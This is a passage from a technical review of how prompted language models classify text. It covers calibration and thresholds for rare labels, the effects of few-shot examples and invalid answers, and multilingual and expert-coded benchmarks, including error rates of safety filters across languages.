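The answer changes to "negative". With two labels, this correction amounts to raising the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.618. Renormalising does not change which label has the highest probability, but it matters if software later applies a cut-off. For another prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. In practice, they averaged the probabilities over three contentless inputs, and the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 rose by up to 30 percentage points.

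Later results are mixed, because a model's answer to "N/A" may be a poor guide to its preferences on real texts. Bhatt and Ivanova found that contextual calibration raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B by 7 to 12 points on yes-or-no questions but lowered it by 9.5 to 14 points on four-option questions, where the model had little bias to remove. The version trained to follow instructions lost at most 1.7 points on the four-option questions.

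Their own method measures the model's preference for each label on real questions. It averages each label's log-probability over 100 questions with known answers, divided equally among the labels, and subtracts that average from that label's later scores. On a set of reading questions, this raised the base model's accuracy from 59% to 88%. The instruction-tuned version started at 87% and gained only two percentage points.

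A correction measured in one setting rarely works in another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. By that standard, 10% of transfers to a different prompt or model succeeded, as did 22% of transfers to a different dataset. Anyone who edits the prompt or switches to a newer model should therefore measure the correction again.

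### What equal frequencies do to a rare label

Contextual calibration pushes the model towards using all labels equally often, which is reasonable if they are equally common. Lin and You instead use labelled texts to learn a weight for each label, and multiply the label's probability by it. They search for the weights that best combine high accuracy with small gaps in recall between labels. On the news articles, the recall of "technology" rose from 19% to 84%, while its precision fell from 96% to 84%. Overall accuracy still rose from 75% to 88%.

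The correction raised the share of non-technology articles that the model wrongly labeled as technology from 0.3% to 5.4%. If technology stories made up only 1% of the news and the model's error rates stayed the same, the correction would reduce precision from about 40% to 14%.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are threats, and that on an empty input the model gives "threat" a probability of 0.10 and "not a threat" 0.90. Dividing each label's score by its empty-input probability multiplies the odds of a threat by nine. This lowers the original score above which a message is labeled a threat from 0.50 to 0.10. Some of the newly flagged messages are threats, but many more are innocent, because there are 99 innocent messages for every threat.

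An estimate of the real prevalence can go into the same calculation:

corrected score = model's probability × estimated prevalence / probability on the empty input

The scores are then renormalised as before. At 1% prevalence, the cut-off on the model's original score becomes 0.92. The counts below are invented.

| Correction | Cut-off on original score | Threats found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
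|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Towards equal frequencies | 0.10 | 85 | 500 | 85% | 15% |
| Towards 1% prevalence | 0.92 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 75% |

Correcting towards equal frequencies raises balanced accuracy from 0.75 to 0.90, which would look like a large improvement in a paper that reported only that measure. The prevalence correction makes the fewest errors in total, 80 against 515, but misses 70 of the 100 threats. It also assumes that the answer to an empty input is a fair measure of the model's preference, an assumption that Bhatt and Ivanova's results put in doubt.

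A more direct approach is to choose a threshold for each label using labelled texts and the relative harm of the two errors. In this example, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 finds 35 more threats but adds 450 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed threat is at least 13 times as harmful as a false alarm. The best threshold can also differ between languages. In a language where 10% of messages were threats, the prevalence correction would leave the threshold at 0.50 if the model gave the same answer to an empty input.

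On the drug-interaction data, the results depended heavily on the goal of the correction. When Lin and colleagues chose corrections for accuracy alone, Llama-2-13B reached 82% accuracy with a COBias of 40 points. A classifier that gave every text the same one of the five labels would also have a COBias of 40, because four of the ten pairs of labels would differ in accuracy by 100 points and the other six would not differ. The corrected classifier therefore probably answered "negative" almost every time. Adding balance to the goal reduced COBias to 16 points and accuracy to 53%. Which version is better depends on whether someone wants to find the interactions or to classify most drug pairs correctly.

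### Corrections that need the model's probabilities

All of these calibration methods need a probability for every label. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read these probabilities directly, but commercial interfaces may not provide them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense noted in 2025 that many proprietary models did not provide full probabilities, and that OpenAI's interface returned probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens. Lin and You had earlier run into the same limit with ChatGPT. Rare labels are the most likely to be missing from such a list, and these methods cannot reweight a label without its probability.

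A user can get around the limit by asking a separate yes-or-no question for each label, since "yes" and "no" will usually both be among the top 20 tokens. This takes more calls and changes the model's task, so the user needs to measure the error rates again. A user can also ask the model to write down probabilities, as Meher did for terrorist attacks, and set a threshold on them. The threshold can work even if the numbers are not true probabilities, as long as texts with the label tend to get higher numbers. If the interface returns only a label, the remaining options are to change the prompt or its examples.

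### Whether examples help rare labels

A *few-shot* prompt includes worked examples, and a *zero-shot* prompt does not. Including an example of every label reduces COBias somewhat, though not on every task. Averaged over Lin and You's seven tasks, Llama-2-13B's COBias was 40.5 points with one random example, 39.2 with five random examples, and 25.6 with one example for each label. On a task of sorting questions by type, however, it was 35.9 points with one random example and 38.2 with one for each label.

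*TransMode-LLM* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) tested a more imbalanced task, in which models read descriptions of trips and chose among six ways of travelling. School buses accounted for 2.1% of trips. In one test, adding examples raised GPT-4o-mini's macro F1 by 10% while its accuracy stayed at 47.5%, which suggests that the examples helped somewhat with the smaller categories. In the largest test, adding an example lowered the accuracy of o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, from 57.5% to 54.0%, although its macro F1 rose slightly.

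This is weak evidence for rare labels. Zhang and Xu tried between 1 and 10 examples and reported the results for whichever number gave the best accuracy, which favours few-shot prompts. The test sets also seem to be tiny. In the smallest, every model's accuracy is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 trips. A set of that size would probably contain at most one school bus trip, so a single answer could change the macro F1 substantially.

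Badly balanced examples can be worse than none. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. They tested the same 200 answers with different sets of four examples in the prompt. People accepted 56.5% of the answers. The model accepted about 55% with two "yes" and two "no" examples, and 86% with three "yes" examples. Three "no" examples did not cause a corresponding drop, as the model still accepted 58%.

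The extra "yes" answers were mostly mistakes. Recall for "yes" rose from 73% with three "no" examples in the prompt to 94% with three "yes" examples, but the false positive rate also doubled, from 38% to 76%. A second dataset showed the same pattern. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to an existing lean towards "yes" that extra "yes" examples reinforce. However, the results with balanced prompts show little sign of that lean, and Bhatt and Ivanova found a lean towards "no" on their yes-or-no questions. The experiment also used only one set of examples for each skew, and the set with three "yes" examples had a different mix of question types. The increase is large enough to take seriously, but the claim that the bias runs in only one direction needs testing with more sets of examples.

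Using equal numbers of examples for each label and repeating the test with several sets of examples are simple precautions. But balanced examples do not show that one label is rare, and may even imply that all labels are equally common. Precision therefore still needs to be measured at the real prevalence.

### Answers that match no label

Examples can also change whether the model gives a usable answer. In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo sort 900 texts about elections into six kinds of manipulation, such as conspiracy and impersonation. They ran each prompt six times on every text and counted the result as a failure if no run gave a valid label in the required format.

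| Prompt | Failed texts | Share of 900 | Parsing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions, no examples | 13 | 1.4% | 0 |
| Two examples for each label added | 476 | 52.9% | 337 |
| Fuller definitions, guiding questions and one example for each label | 44 | 4.9% | 0 |

Madhavan and colleagues report 38 times as many failures with few-shot as with zero-shot prompts, but they calculated this from rounded percentages, and the counts give about 37. Most of the failures were parsing errors, meaning that the software could not read a label from the answer. Some of those answers contained a valid label. For example, "Classification: Conspiracy" failed because the software accepted only answers that started with the label itself. A more lenient parser would recover such cases. An interface that forces the model to choose from a fixed list might prevent them, but the experiment did not test one.

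Other failures occurred because the prompt offered no label for texts without manipulation, so answers such as "None" and "Not Applicable" counted as parsing errors. Adding a residual category would make these answers valid, although models can misuse such categories too. The counting may also have been faulty. In one published example, five of the six runs chose the correct label, "Discrediting", yet the final result was a failure, which contradicts the stated rule. The experiment is good evidence that examples can break the format of a model's answers, but the 37-fold increase was measured with one model, one set of examples and one rather strict parser.

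Invalid answers distort scores most when they are concentrated on one label. This is a particular risk in content moderation, because threats and slurs may well set off safety filters more often than harmless posts do. Thirteen of the election texts got no response under any prompt, and Madhavan and colleagues say such cases typically involve texts that set off these filters. If a model refuses to label 12 of 20 threats and correctly labels six of the other eight, its recall is 75% when the refusals are left out and 30% when they count as misses.

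Almost one-third of GPT-OSS 120B's answers matched no label, and Ajayi and colleagues excluded them. Their test set had only 20 posts labelled "personality disorder", so excluding a few of those could completely change the result for that label. The exclusion also makes the comparison with their fine-tuned classifiers uneven, because the classifiers had to label every post.

Replacing an invalid answer with a default label distorts results in a different way. Ahmad and colleagues counted unreadable answers as "no" and found that dropping them instead did not change the ranking of their prompts. Without such a check, a default of "not a threat" can make a broken classifier look as accurate as one that labels everything "not a threat".

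## Experiments that put the same text in several languages

Suppose a classifier that detects threats has an F1 of 0.80 on English posts and 0.60 on Swahili posts. The classifier may be worse at Swahili, but the Swahili posts may also be harder to classify or contain a smaller share of threats. Translating one test set into every language produces a *parallel test set*, which removes most of the other explanations. Each text keeps its content and, in principle, its correct label, so every language has the same share of threats and the F1 scores are comparable.

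When a classifier performs differently on the same text in two languages, the gap comes from the language, the translation, or both. A model may read Swahili well but miss a threat because the translation no longer conveys it. Translation quality also varies between languages. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built a safety filter for 100 languages and tested it on machine-translated benchmarks. They used one translation system for low-resource Indian languages and another for most other low-resource languages, so comparing the filter's results in Marathi and Hausa partly compares the two translation systems.

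### Safety filters in ten African languages

A safety filter is a classifier that reads a chatbot's prompts or answers and flags the harmful ones. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested eight such filters and seven general-purpose models. They started from English questions that health workers, lawyers, teachers and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for a chatbot. Two other models then wrote a pair of conversations for each question, one that followed the rules and one that broke at least one. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into African languages.

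The models had to decide whether each conversation broke the rules. The table gives F1 for eight of the 15.

| Model | All in English | Conversation translated | Conversation and rules translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (671B) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Qwen-3.1 (8B) | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
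| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| NeMoGuard (8B) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Six of the 15 models scored between 97 and 99 in English. The same six scored 69 to 88 with the conversation translated, and 72 to 81 with the rules translated as well.

With everything translated, CultureGuard had an F1 of 67, the same as a filter that flagged every conversation. Every question produced one conversation of each kind, so about half of them should be violations, and flagging them all would give a recall of 100% and a precision of about 50%. Abdullahi and colleagues also found that CultureGuard missed a larger share of violations in English than in either translated condition, so its lower F1 in African languages must come from false alarms. The figures imply that it flagged at least half of the harmless conversations. NeMoGuard, by contrast, caught almost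 no violations.

Error rates also differed among the African languages. With everything translated, the models misclassified 24% of conversations in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. These figures are not strictly comparable, because each language received scenarios from its own country (Kenya for Swahili, Malawi for Nyanja). An automatic check on translation quality also kept all 435 Swahili items but only 39 of 144 in Nyanja, and it rejected so much of an eleventh language, Tumbuka, that the researchers dropped that language. With 39 conversations, sampling error alone can move one model's error rate by about 16 percentage points in either direction.

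### Over-flagging in Hindi and Thai

F1 does not show whether a filter flags too much or too little in a language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by Astroware AI on its own filter, gives the two error rates separately. It tests the filter on PolyGuardPrompts, a 17-language benchmark made up largely of human-checked translations of English prompts. The filter has two versions, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

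| Language | False positive rate, 0.8B | Share of harmful prompts missed, 0.8B | False positive rate, 4B | Share of harmful prompts missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Ten other European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
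| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |

The report is inconsistent about which test produced these figures, but its averages match the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts. It labels the last two rows "Southeast Asian" and "Indic", groups that include only Thai and Hindi, respectively, in PolyGuardPrompts.

Out of 1,000 harmless prompts, the smaller filter would flag 685 in Hindi and 221 in English. It also misses more harmful prompts in Hindi, so changing the cut-off would not fix the problem, because that reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. The larger model has fewer false alarms in Hindi and Thai but misses more harmful prompts.

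On the same test, the filter has a lower false positive rate in the other European languages than in English, and about the same rate in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic as in English. The report's text makes every other language look far worse than English because it compares them with an English false positive rate of 4.3%, which comes from seven different benchmarks.

### The language of the instructions

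In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2026) varied the language of the prompt's instructions and kept the texts fixed. Six open-weight models had to decide whether an existing fact-check was relevant to a social media post. The posts were in their original languages, 20 in all. GPT-4.1 translated the instructions, and native or proficient speakers reviewed the translations.

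The table gives macro F1 for seven of the languages, averaged over the six models and four prompt styles, on pairs where the post and fact-check were in the same language.

| Language of the posts | English instructions | Instructions in the same language | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 75.6 | 76.9 | +1.3 |
| Thai | 72.5 | 66.6 | −5.9 |
| English | 71.2 | 71.2 | none |
| Korean | 69.0 | 61.2 | −7.8 |
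| Burmese | 66.8 | 52.0 | −14.8 |
| German | 64.4 | 69.0 | +4.6 |
| Dutch | 63.7 | 67.8 | +4.2 |

Only the comparison within each row is controlled. The posts differ from row to row, so German's low score with English instructions may just mean that the German pairs were hard to judge.

With English instructions, Qwen3 14B scored 79.0 on Burmese posts and 79.5 on English ones. With Burmese instructions, its score on the same Burmese posts fell to 54.2. The model could evidently extract enough from the Burmese posts to match them with fact-checks, perhaps helped by names and numbers, but it could not follow the task when the instructions were in Burmese. Part of the drop came from the format of the answers. With Burmese instructions, 9.3% of answers contained no label the software could read, compared with less than 3% for every other language.

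Translating the prompt lowered macro F1 by 4.0 points on average when the prompt was a bare question, but raised it by 2.0 points when the prompt also described the task. Letting Qwen3 8B reason before answering reduced its drop in macro F1 on the bare question from 6.0 points to 2.5.

Vykopal and colleagues also tried Chinese instructions, although none of the posts were in Chinese. Five of the six models did worse than with English instructions. Both Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, lost more than six points. Plenty of text in a language is apparently not enough for instructions in that language to work as well as English ones.

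The African test supports the same conclusion. Translating the rules as well as the conversation lowered F1 for 11 of the 15 models. For the 120B version of gpt-oss-safeguard, translating the rules alone lowered F1 from 81.5 to 52.0.

### Label descriptions in Vietnamese

Label descriptions can also be in either language. In their October 2026 study, Ha and colleagues gave four models English, Vietnamese or bilingual label descriptions on 13 Vietnamese classification tasks. The table shows how macro F1 changed relative to English descriptions, averaged over the 12 tasks that all four models could attempt.

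| Model | Vietnamese descriptions | Both languages together |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Quyet | +0.4 | −5.5 |
| LAYA | +1.4 | −4.5 |
| GLiNER | −7.3 | −9.8 |

Giving both languages sounds like the safe choice, but it was the worst option for three of the four models.

Scores on single tasks also changed much more than the averages did. Vietnamese descriptions raised Quyet's macro F1 by 21.1 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and lowered it by 14.2 points on a hate speech dataset. On the hate speech dataset, the new descriptions corrected 147 of Quyet's wrong answers but made 1,247 of its correct answers wrong, largely because the model began to label clean comments as offensive.

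JEV had the highest macro F1 on 11 of the 13 tasks with English descriptions, but which model scores best can depend on the metric. On a dataset of topics in student posts, JEV had a higher macro F1 than GLiNER (37.3 against 27.1) but a lower accuracy (51.8% against 62.3%). GLiNER, Quyet and LAYA have only about 300 million parameters each, and much larger language models may be less sensitive to the language of the descriptions.

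### Where English does not come first

Vykopal and colleagues gave six models English instructions in four prompt styles. Averaged over the four styles, scores were highest in English for only one model, Llama 3.1 70B. They were highest in Arabic for three models, and in Bulgarian and Hindi for one each. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that most models perform best in English. They also do not prove that the models read Arabic better than English, because the posts differ between languages.

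*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly puzzling result. Three prompted models sorted orthopaedic notes into six categories, such as spinal, hip and bone problems. The balanced test had 1,000 notes per category in each of English, Hindi and Punjabi, all originally written in those languages. The label names stayed in English. A 7B DeepSeek model scored higher in Hindi (F1 of 0.33) than in English (0.22) or Punjabi (0.13).

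DeepSeek's higher score in Hindi probably reflects the notes rather than its ability in the language, because all five fine-tuned classifiers in the study also scored higher in Hindi than in English. Even DistilBERT, a model built mainly for English, had a macro F1 of 0.81 in Hindi and 0.69 in English. The simplest explanation is that the Hindi notes were easier to classify, perhaps because they used more standard phrases. The other two prompted models did not show this pattern. Mistral scored 0.21 in English and 0.10 in Hindi, and Zephyr scored below 0.08 in all three languages. These scores are all too low for practical use, so the result is mainly a warning that gaps between languages can mislead in either direction when the texts are not parallel.

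In the parallel tests, too, some filters did better outside English. PolyGuard scored slightly higher in African languages than in English, though it was never better than a filter that flags everything. HaloGuard had a lower false positive rate in other European languages than in English, and this result is more convincing because the filter still caught about 99% of harmful prompts in those languages.

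### Separating the possible causes

Researchers usually attribute performance gaps between languages to a shortage of training text, poor tokenisation, English label names or a mismatch between cultures. These explanations are hard to separate because a language with little text online often has the other problems too.

**Training text.** Comparing Swahili with Ewe helps to rule out bad translation as the cause of errors. The translated conversations had almost the same automatic quality scores in both languages (97.0 and 96.9), and the translated rules had similar scores too. But with the rules in English, the models misclassified 19% of Swahili conversations and 41% of Ewe ones. Abdullahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' lack of exposure to Ewe. This seems the most likely explanation, but it isn't certain, because the scenarios came from different countries and the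 translations were scored by a GPT model that may be unreliable on Ewe. The amount of training text also seems to be only a rough guide to performance in general, given the weak correlations that Massoud and Ahmadi found across 833 languages.

A tokeniser built mostly on English tends to cut words in other scripts into many short pieces, and the model has to reassemble the meaning from them. Ha and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of this when they removed the accents and other marks from Vietnamese text. The language and subject stayed the same, but macro F1 fell by 9.5 to 15.5 points on average, depending on the model. Replacing words with slang spellings lowered it by only about one point or less. Removing the marks changes the tokens, but it also destroys information, because many Vietnamese words differ only in their marks. Separating the two effects would require models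 that differ only in their tokenisers.

English label names and instructions do not look like the main cause of the gaps between languages, because translating them did not help consistently. Translation improved results in German and Dutch, made them much worse in Burmese and Korean, and had little average effect on three of the four models in the Vietnamese study. Translating the labels is still worth testing for a particular language.

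**Cultural mismatch.** The African test holds culture fixed, because the English conversations concern the same local situations as the translated ones. The best models scored 97 to 99 on the English conversations, so the difficulty in this test was the language rather than the subject. The test doesn't rule out cultural problems in general, because the prompt stated the local rules outright and language models had written the conversations. A filter faces a harder task when it must recognize, without being told, that a remark is an insult in Kano or Kampala.

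A filter's own training data can also create a language gap. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a filter trained at first on data in which only the harmful examples had been translated. The filter learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating harmless examples too reduced the problem. The report doesn't give error rates from before and after the change, but the mechanism is clear, and anyone who trains a filter on translated text could make the same mistake.

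The developers' explanation for the remaining false alarms in Hindi and Thai is much weaker. They say that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups had the smallest shares of harmful examples in the training data, at 28.7% and 30.1%. But the report's own breakdown gives lower shares for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) and for European languages (26.7%), where the filter performs far better. The amount of training data per language is also about the same across these groups, so the cause of the false alarms in Hindi and Thai is still unknown.

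### Translating everything into English first

If a classifier works best in English, one remedy is to translate every text into English before classifying it. In the African results, DeepSeek-3.1 scored 98.4 in English and 83.1 when only the conversations were translated, so a perfect translation back into English would recover about 15 points. Real posts would probably gain less, because these conversations were originally in English and should be unusually easy to translate back.

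Translation adds its own errors, however. If the classifier misses every threat that the translator spoils, then

recall after translation = share of threats that survive translation × recall in English

Suppose the classifier finds 95% of threats in English and 75% in another language. If 90% of threats survive translation into English, translating first raises recall to about 86%. If only 75% survive, recall falls to about 71%. The break-even survival rate is about 79%. False alarms need the same comparison, since a clumsy translation can make a joke look like a threat.

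Translation is especially likely to distort harmful text. *HaloGuard 1.0* used language models to translate English prompts for its training data. Some models refused to translate harmful requests, and one refusal in Swahili entered the data as though it were a harmless prompt. Other translations softened the request or turned slang into polite prose. One model got stuck repeating words in more than 27% of its Yoruba outputs. Translation into English may go better, since models write English more fluently, but refusals and softened threats would cause the same problems. A moderation team that translates text before classifying it should at least count refusals separately and keep the original text for human reviewers.

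Leaving the text alone and writing only the instructions in English takes less work than translating the text, and it avoids a second system that can fail. English instructions did clearly better than translated ones for Burmese, Korean and Thai posts, and for most models in the African test. Instructions in the local language did better for German and Dutch, so the choice still needs to be tested in each language.

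### What translated tests leave out

Real posts contain missing accents, misspellings, slang and switches between languages in mid-sentence, which clean translations leave out. Removing the accents from a Vietnamese hate speech dataset lowered JEV's macro F1 by 16 points, a weakness that a test set of clean translations would not reveal. Translated tests also keep the subjects of the original. An English test set translated into Amharic, however well, contains few of the insults, politicians or ethnic rivalries that matter in Ethiopia. Texts written and labelled in each language, such as the BRIGHTER emotion data, and random samples of real posts, such as HateDay, avoid these problems but don't allow a controlled comparison of the same text across languages.

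Translation can also change the correct label. An insult may become a neutral word, or an idiom may turn into a literal threat. If the translation keeps its original label, a model that classifies the translated text correctly is marked wrong. Mistakes in the original labels also carry over to every translation.

Such changes are hardest to check for in the languages where checking is most needed. Abdullahi and colleagues had one native speaker review 20 items in each of four languages, and used the results to set a minimum quality score for all the others. *HaloGuard 1.0* used a language model to check whether translations kept their harmful intent. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate, so the check was switched off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

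## Tests on text already coded by human experts

Political scientists and linguists keep large collections of hand-coded original text, which researchers now use to test prompted classifiers. These texts contain the slang and local subjects that translated test sets lack, but they do not allow a controlled comparison between languages.

### Nine kinds of attack

Meher had six prompted models and three fine-tuned classifiers label 2,000 incidents from the Global Terrorism Database, all from 2017 or later. In the full test data for those years, bombings are 95 times as frequent as hijackings. The best prompted model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a micro F1 of 0.730 and a macro F1 of 0.602. The best fine-tuned classifier reached 0.831 and 0.708. It was ConfliBERT, a small model first trained on writing about armed conflict. Three open-weight models that Meher ran on an ordinary computer did much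 worse, with macro F1 between 0.214 and 0.371.

The table gives F1 for each label. The shares come from the full test data.

| Attack type | Share of labels | ConfliBERT (fine-tuned) | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing/Explosion | 35.9% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Armed Assault | 25.5% | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Unknown | 10.6% | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
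| Facility/Infrastructure Attack | 10.3% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Kidnapping | 8.7% | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Assassination | 7.4% | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Unarmed Assault | 0.8% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Barricade Incident | 0.6% | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Hijacking | 0.4% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The commercial models fail on "Unknown", even though it is the third most common label in the data. Gemini does better on hijackings, the rarest label, than on armed assaults. A prompted model has only the label's name and a line or two of instructions to go on, and the name "hijacking" roughly describes the attacks it covers. "Unknown" is a residual category, and Meher argues that a model can learn what the database's coders meant by it only from labelled examples. None of the five examples in the prompt had this label. Without it, the gap in macro F1 between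 ConfliBERT and Gemini would shrink from 0.11 to about 0.04.

Meher writes that all six prompted models score below 0.13 on "Unknown", but the appendix lists 0.13 for Llama 3.1 and 0.17 for Gemma 2. These are two of the weakest models overall, so their slightly higher scores here are not a reason to choose them. The prompt may also have hurt the scores on assassinations, because one of its examples gives "Assassination" a probability of 0.4 for gunmen who opened fire on civilians in a market.

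The scores for the two rarest labels are unreliable because the sample contained only 8 hijackings and 12 barricade incidents. Finding one more hijacking would raise recall by 12.5 percentage points, so Gemini's lead over ConfliBERT on that label could easily be due to chance. Meher also tested the fine-tuned classifiers on all 37,709 incidents, which include 233 barricade incidents. On the barricade label, ConfliBERT scored 0.49 on the full data and 0.35 on the sample, while Confli-mBERT, another fine-tuned classifier, scored 0.24 on the full data and exactly zero on the sample.

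### Fifty-six codes for election promises

At the Manifesto Project, an international research project, trained coders split party manifestos into single statements and give each one a code. The 56 main codes, such as "Welfare State Expansion" and "Market Regulation", belong to seven broad domains, such as the economy. In *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, Li and Fang (2026) turned this material into ManifestoBench, a test of 150,000 statements in 32 languages from 513 manifestos. The prompt contains the code titles, some decision rules and eight short examples.

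Four cheaper models chose the exact code for 21.1% to 34.3% of the 150,000 statements. Always giving the same code would have been right for at most 3.3%, so the models' choices clearly depended on what the statements said. Li and Fang then ran these models and a stronger one from each company on the same 30,000 statements, and the stronger models got 30.9% to 48.4% of the codes right.

| Company | Cheaper model | Exact code | Right domain | Stronger model | Exact code | Right domain |
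|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-nano | 34% | 53% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 62% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 32% | 57% | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48% | 65% |
| Alibaba | Qwen Flash | 31% | 55% | Qwen3.8 Max | 41% | 62% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 38% | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31% | 53% |

A researcher who needs only the seven domains would get much better results than one who needs the codes. Even when Li and Fang told the four cheaper models the correct domain and listed only its codes, the models chose the wrong code for 45% to 50% of statements.

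A stronger model can also be worse at a particular distinction. The most frequent confusion for all eight models was labelling statements that favour limits on economic growth as "Environmental Protection". GPT-5.4-nano mislabelled 51% of these statements this way, and GPT-5.6 Sol 61%. The share rose from 46% to 64% between the two Google models and from 38% to 60% between the two Alibaba models, although overall accuracy rose by 10 to 16 points in each of these pairs. Someone studying green parties could therefore upgrade to a model with higher overall accuracy and get worse data on support for limiting growth.

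Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. Li and Fang raised the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, from 0 to 0.7 in six settings. Exact accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in each setting, but 24% to 36% of individual answers changed. Reversing the order of the codes within each domain changed 24% of GPT-5.4-nano's answers but moved its accuracy by only 0.3 points. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that each label's error rate is stable.

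None of these totals measures how well a model would do on an ordinary manifesto. A random sample would have consisted largely of statements about the economy and welfare, so Li and Fang took at most 5,000 statements for each code and every available statement for the scarcest. A code that made up 10% of the original pool of about 550,000 statements would make up only 3.3% of the test. Accuracy on ordinary manifestos will be higher than the benchmark's figure if models recognise that code more often than most, and lower if they recognise it less often. This sampling doesn't distort recall for a single code, but it does distort precision and F1, which depend on prevalence.

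### Scores in different languages

The ManifestoBench results show no sign that models generally classify English text best. Three of the four cheaper models scored 0.1 to 1.3 points higher on the other languages combined than on English, while the fourth, Mistral Small, scored 3.0 points lower on them. The table shows two of the stronger models on ten of the 32 languages.

| Language | Statements | GPT-5.6 Sol, exact code | Gemini 3.8 Flash, exact code | Gemini 3.8 Flash, right domain |
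|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 228 | 57.5% | 60.5% | 75.4% |
| Catalan | 806 | 51.6% | 57.2% | 67.0% |
| Korean | 314 | 46.5% | 55.1% | 70.4% |
| Turkish | 752 | 47.6% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Hungarian | 806 | 46.2% | 52.1% | 69.0% |
| Hebrew | 1,087 | 44.5% | 49.5% | 66.9% |
| English | 5,983 | 42.3% | 45.2% | 61.9% |
| Maltese | 214 | 39.7% | 44.9% | 65.0% |
| French | 1,525 | 39.9% | 44.5% | 62.5% |
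| Greek | 892 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 62.6% |

Higher scores in Estonian than in English probably don't mean that these models read Estonian better, because each language comes with its own countries, parties and mix of codes. Li and Fang treat the comparison as purely descriptive. The one apparent clear failure, in Greek, is more likely due to a harder mix of codes or different habits among the Greek coders than to an inability to read Greek. A model that could not read Greek would also miss the domain, but Gemini found the right domain slightly more often in Greek than in English. The 32 languages are mostly European and include none from South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa.

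For those languages, the best evidence comes from *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), a collection of nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages. Fluent speakers marked each text for anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise, and a text could have several labels. The five prompted models, all open-weight, date from 2023 to early 2025, so the absolute scores are out of date. Muhammad and colleagues gave each model eight worked examples and asked a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion. They also fine-tuned five small multilingual models on the texts in each language that had training data. The table gives the highest macro F1 among the prompted models and among the fine-tuned models.

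| Language | Best prompted model | Best fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 79.7 | 85.5 |
| Russian | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| English | 65.6 | 70.8 |
| German | 59.2 | 64.2 |
| Hausa | 51.9 | 59.6 |
| Portuguese (Mozambique) | 40.4 | 45.9 |
| Igbo | 37.4 | 47.9 |
| Kinyarwanda | 34.4 | 50.6 |
| Swahili | 33.3 | 27.5 |
| Yoruba | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Zulu | 22.0 | no training data |
| Emakhuwa | 20.4 | 21.1 |

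Some of the very large spread between languages comes from differences in the texts. Muhammad and colleagues collected most of the Hindi sentences by asking people to write something emotional on a given topic. Those sentences are probably easier to classify than the English ones, which come largely from personal stories on Reddit. The Yoruba texts are all from news sites.

The fine-tuned classifiers' scores roughly indicate how hard each set of texts is to classify. In Kinyarwanda, a small classifier trained on about 2,500 texts beat the best prompted model by 16 points, so the texts contained clues that the prompted models missed. In Swahili, the fine-tuned classifiers did even worse than the prompted models, which suggests that the texts or their labels are hard for any classifier.

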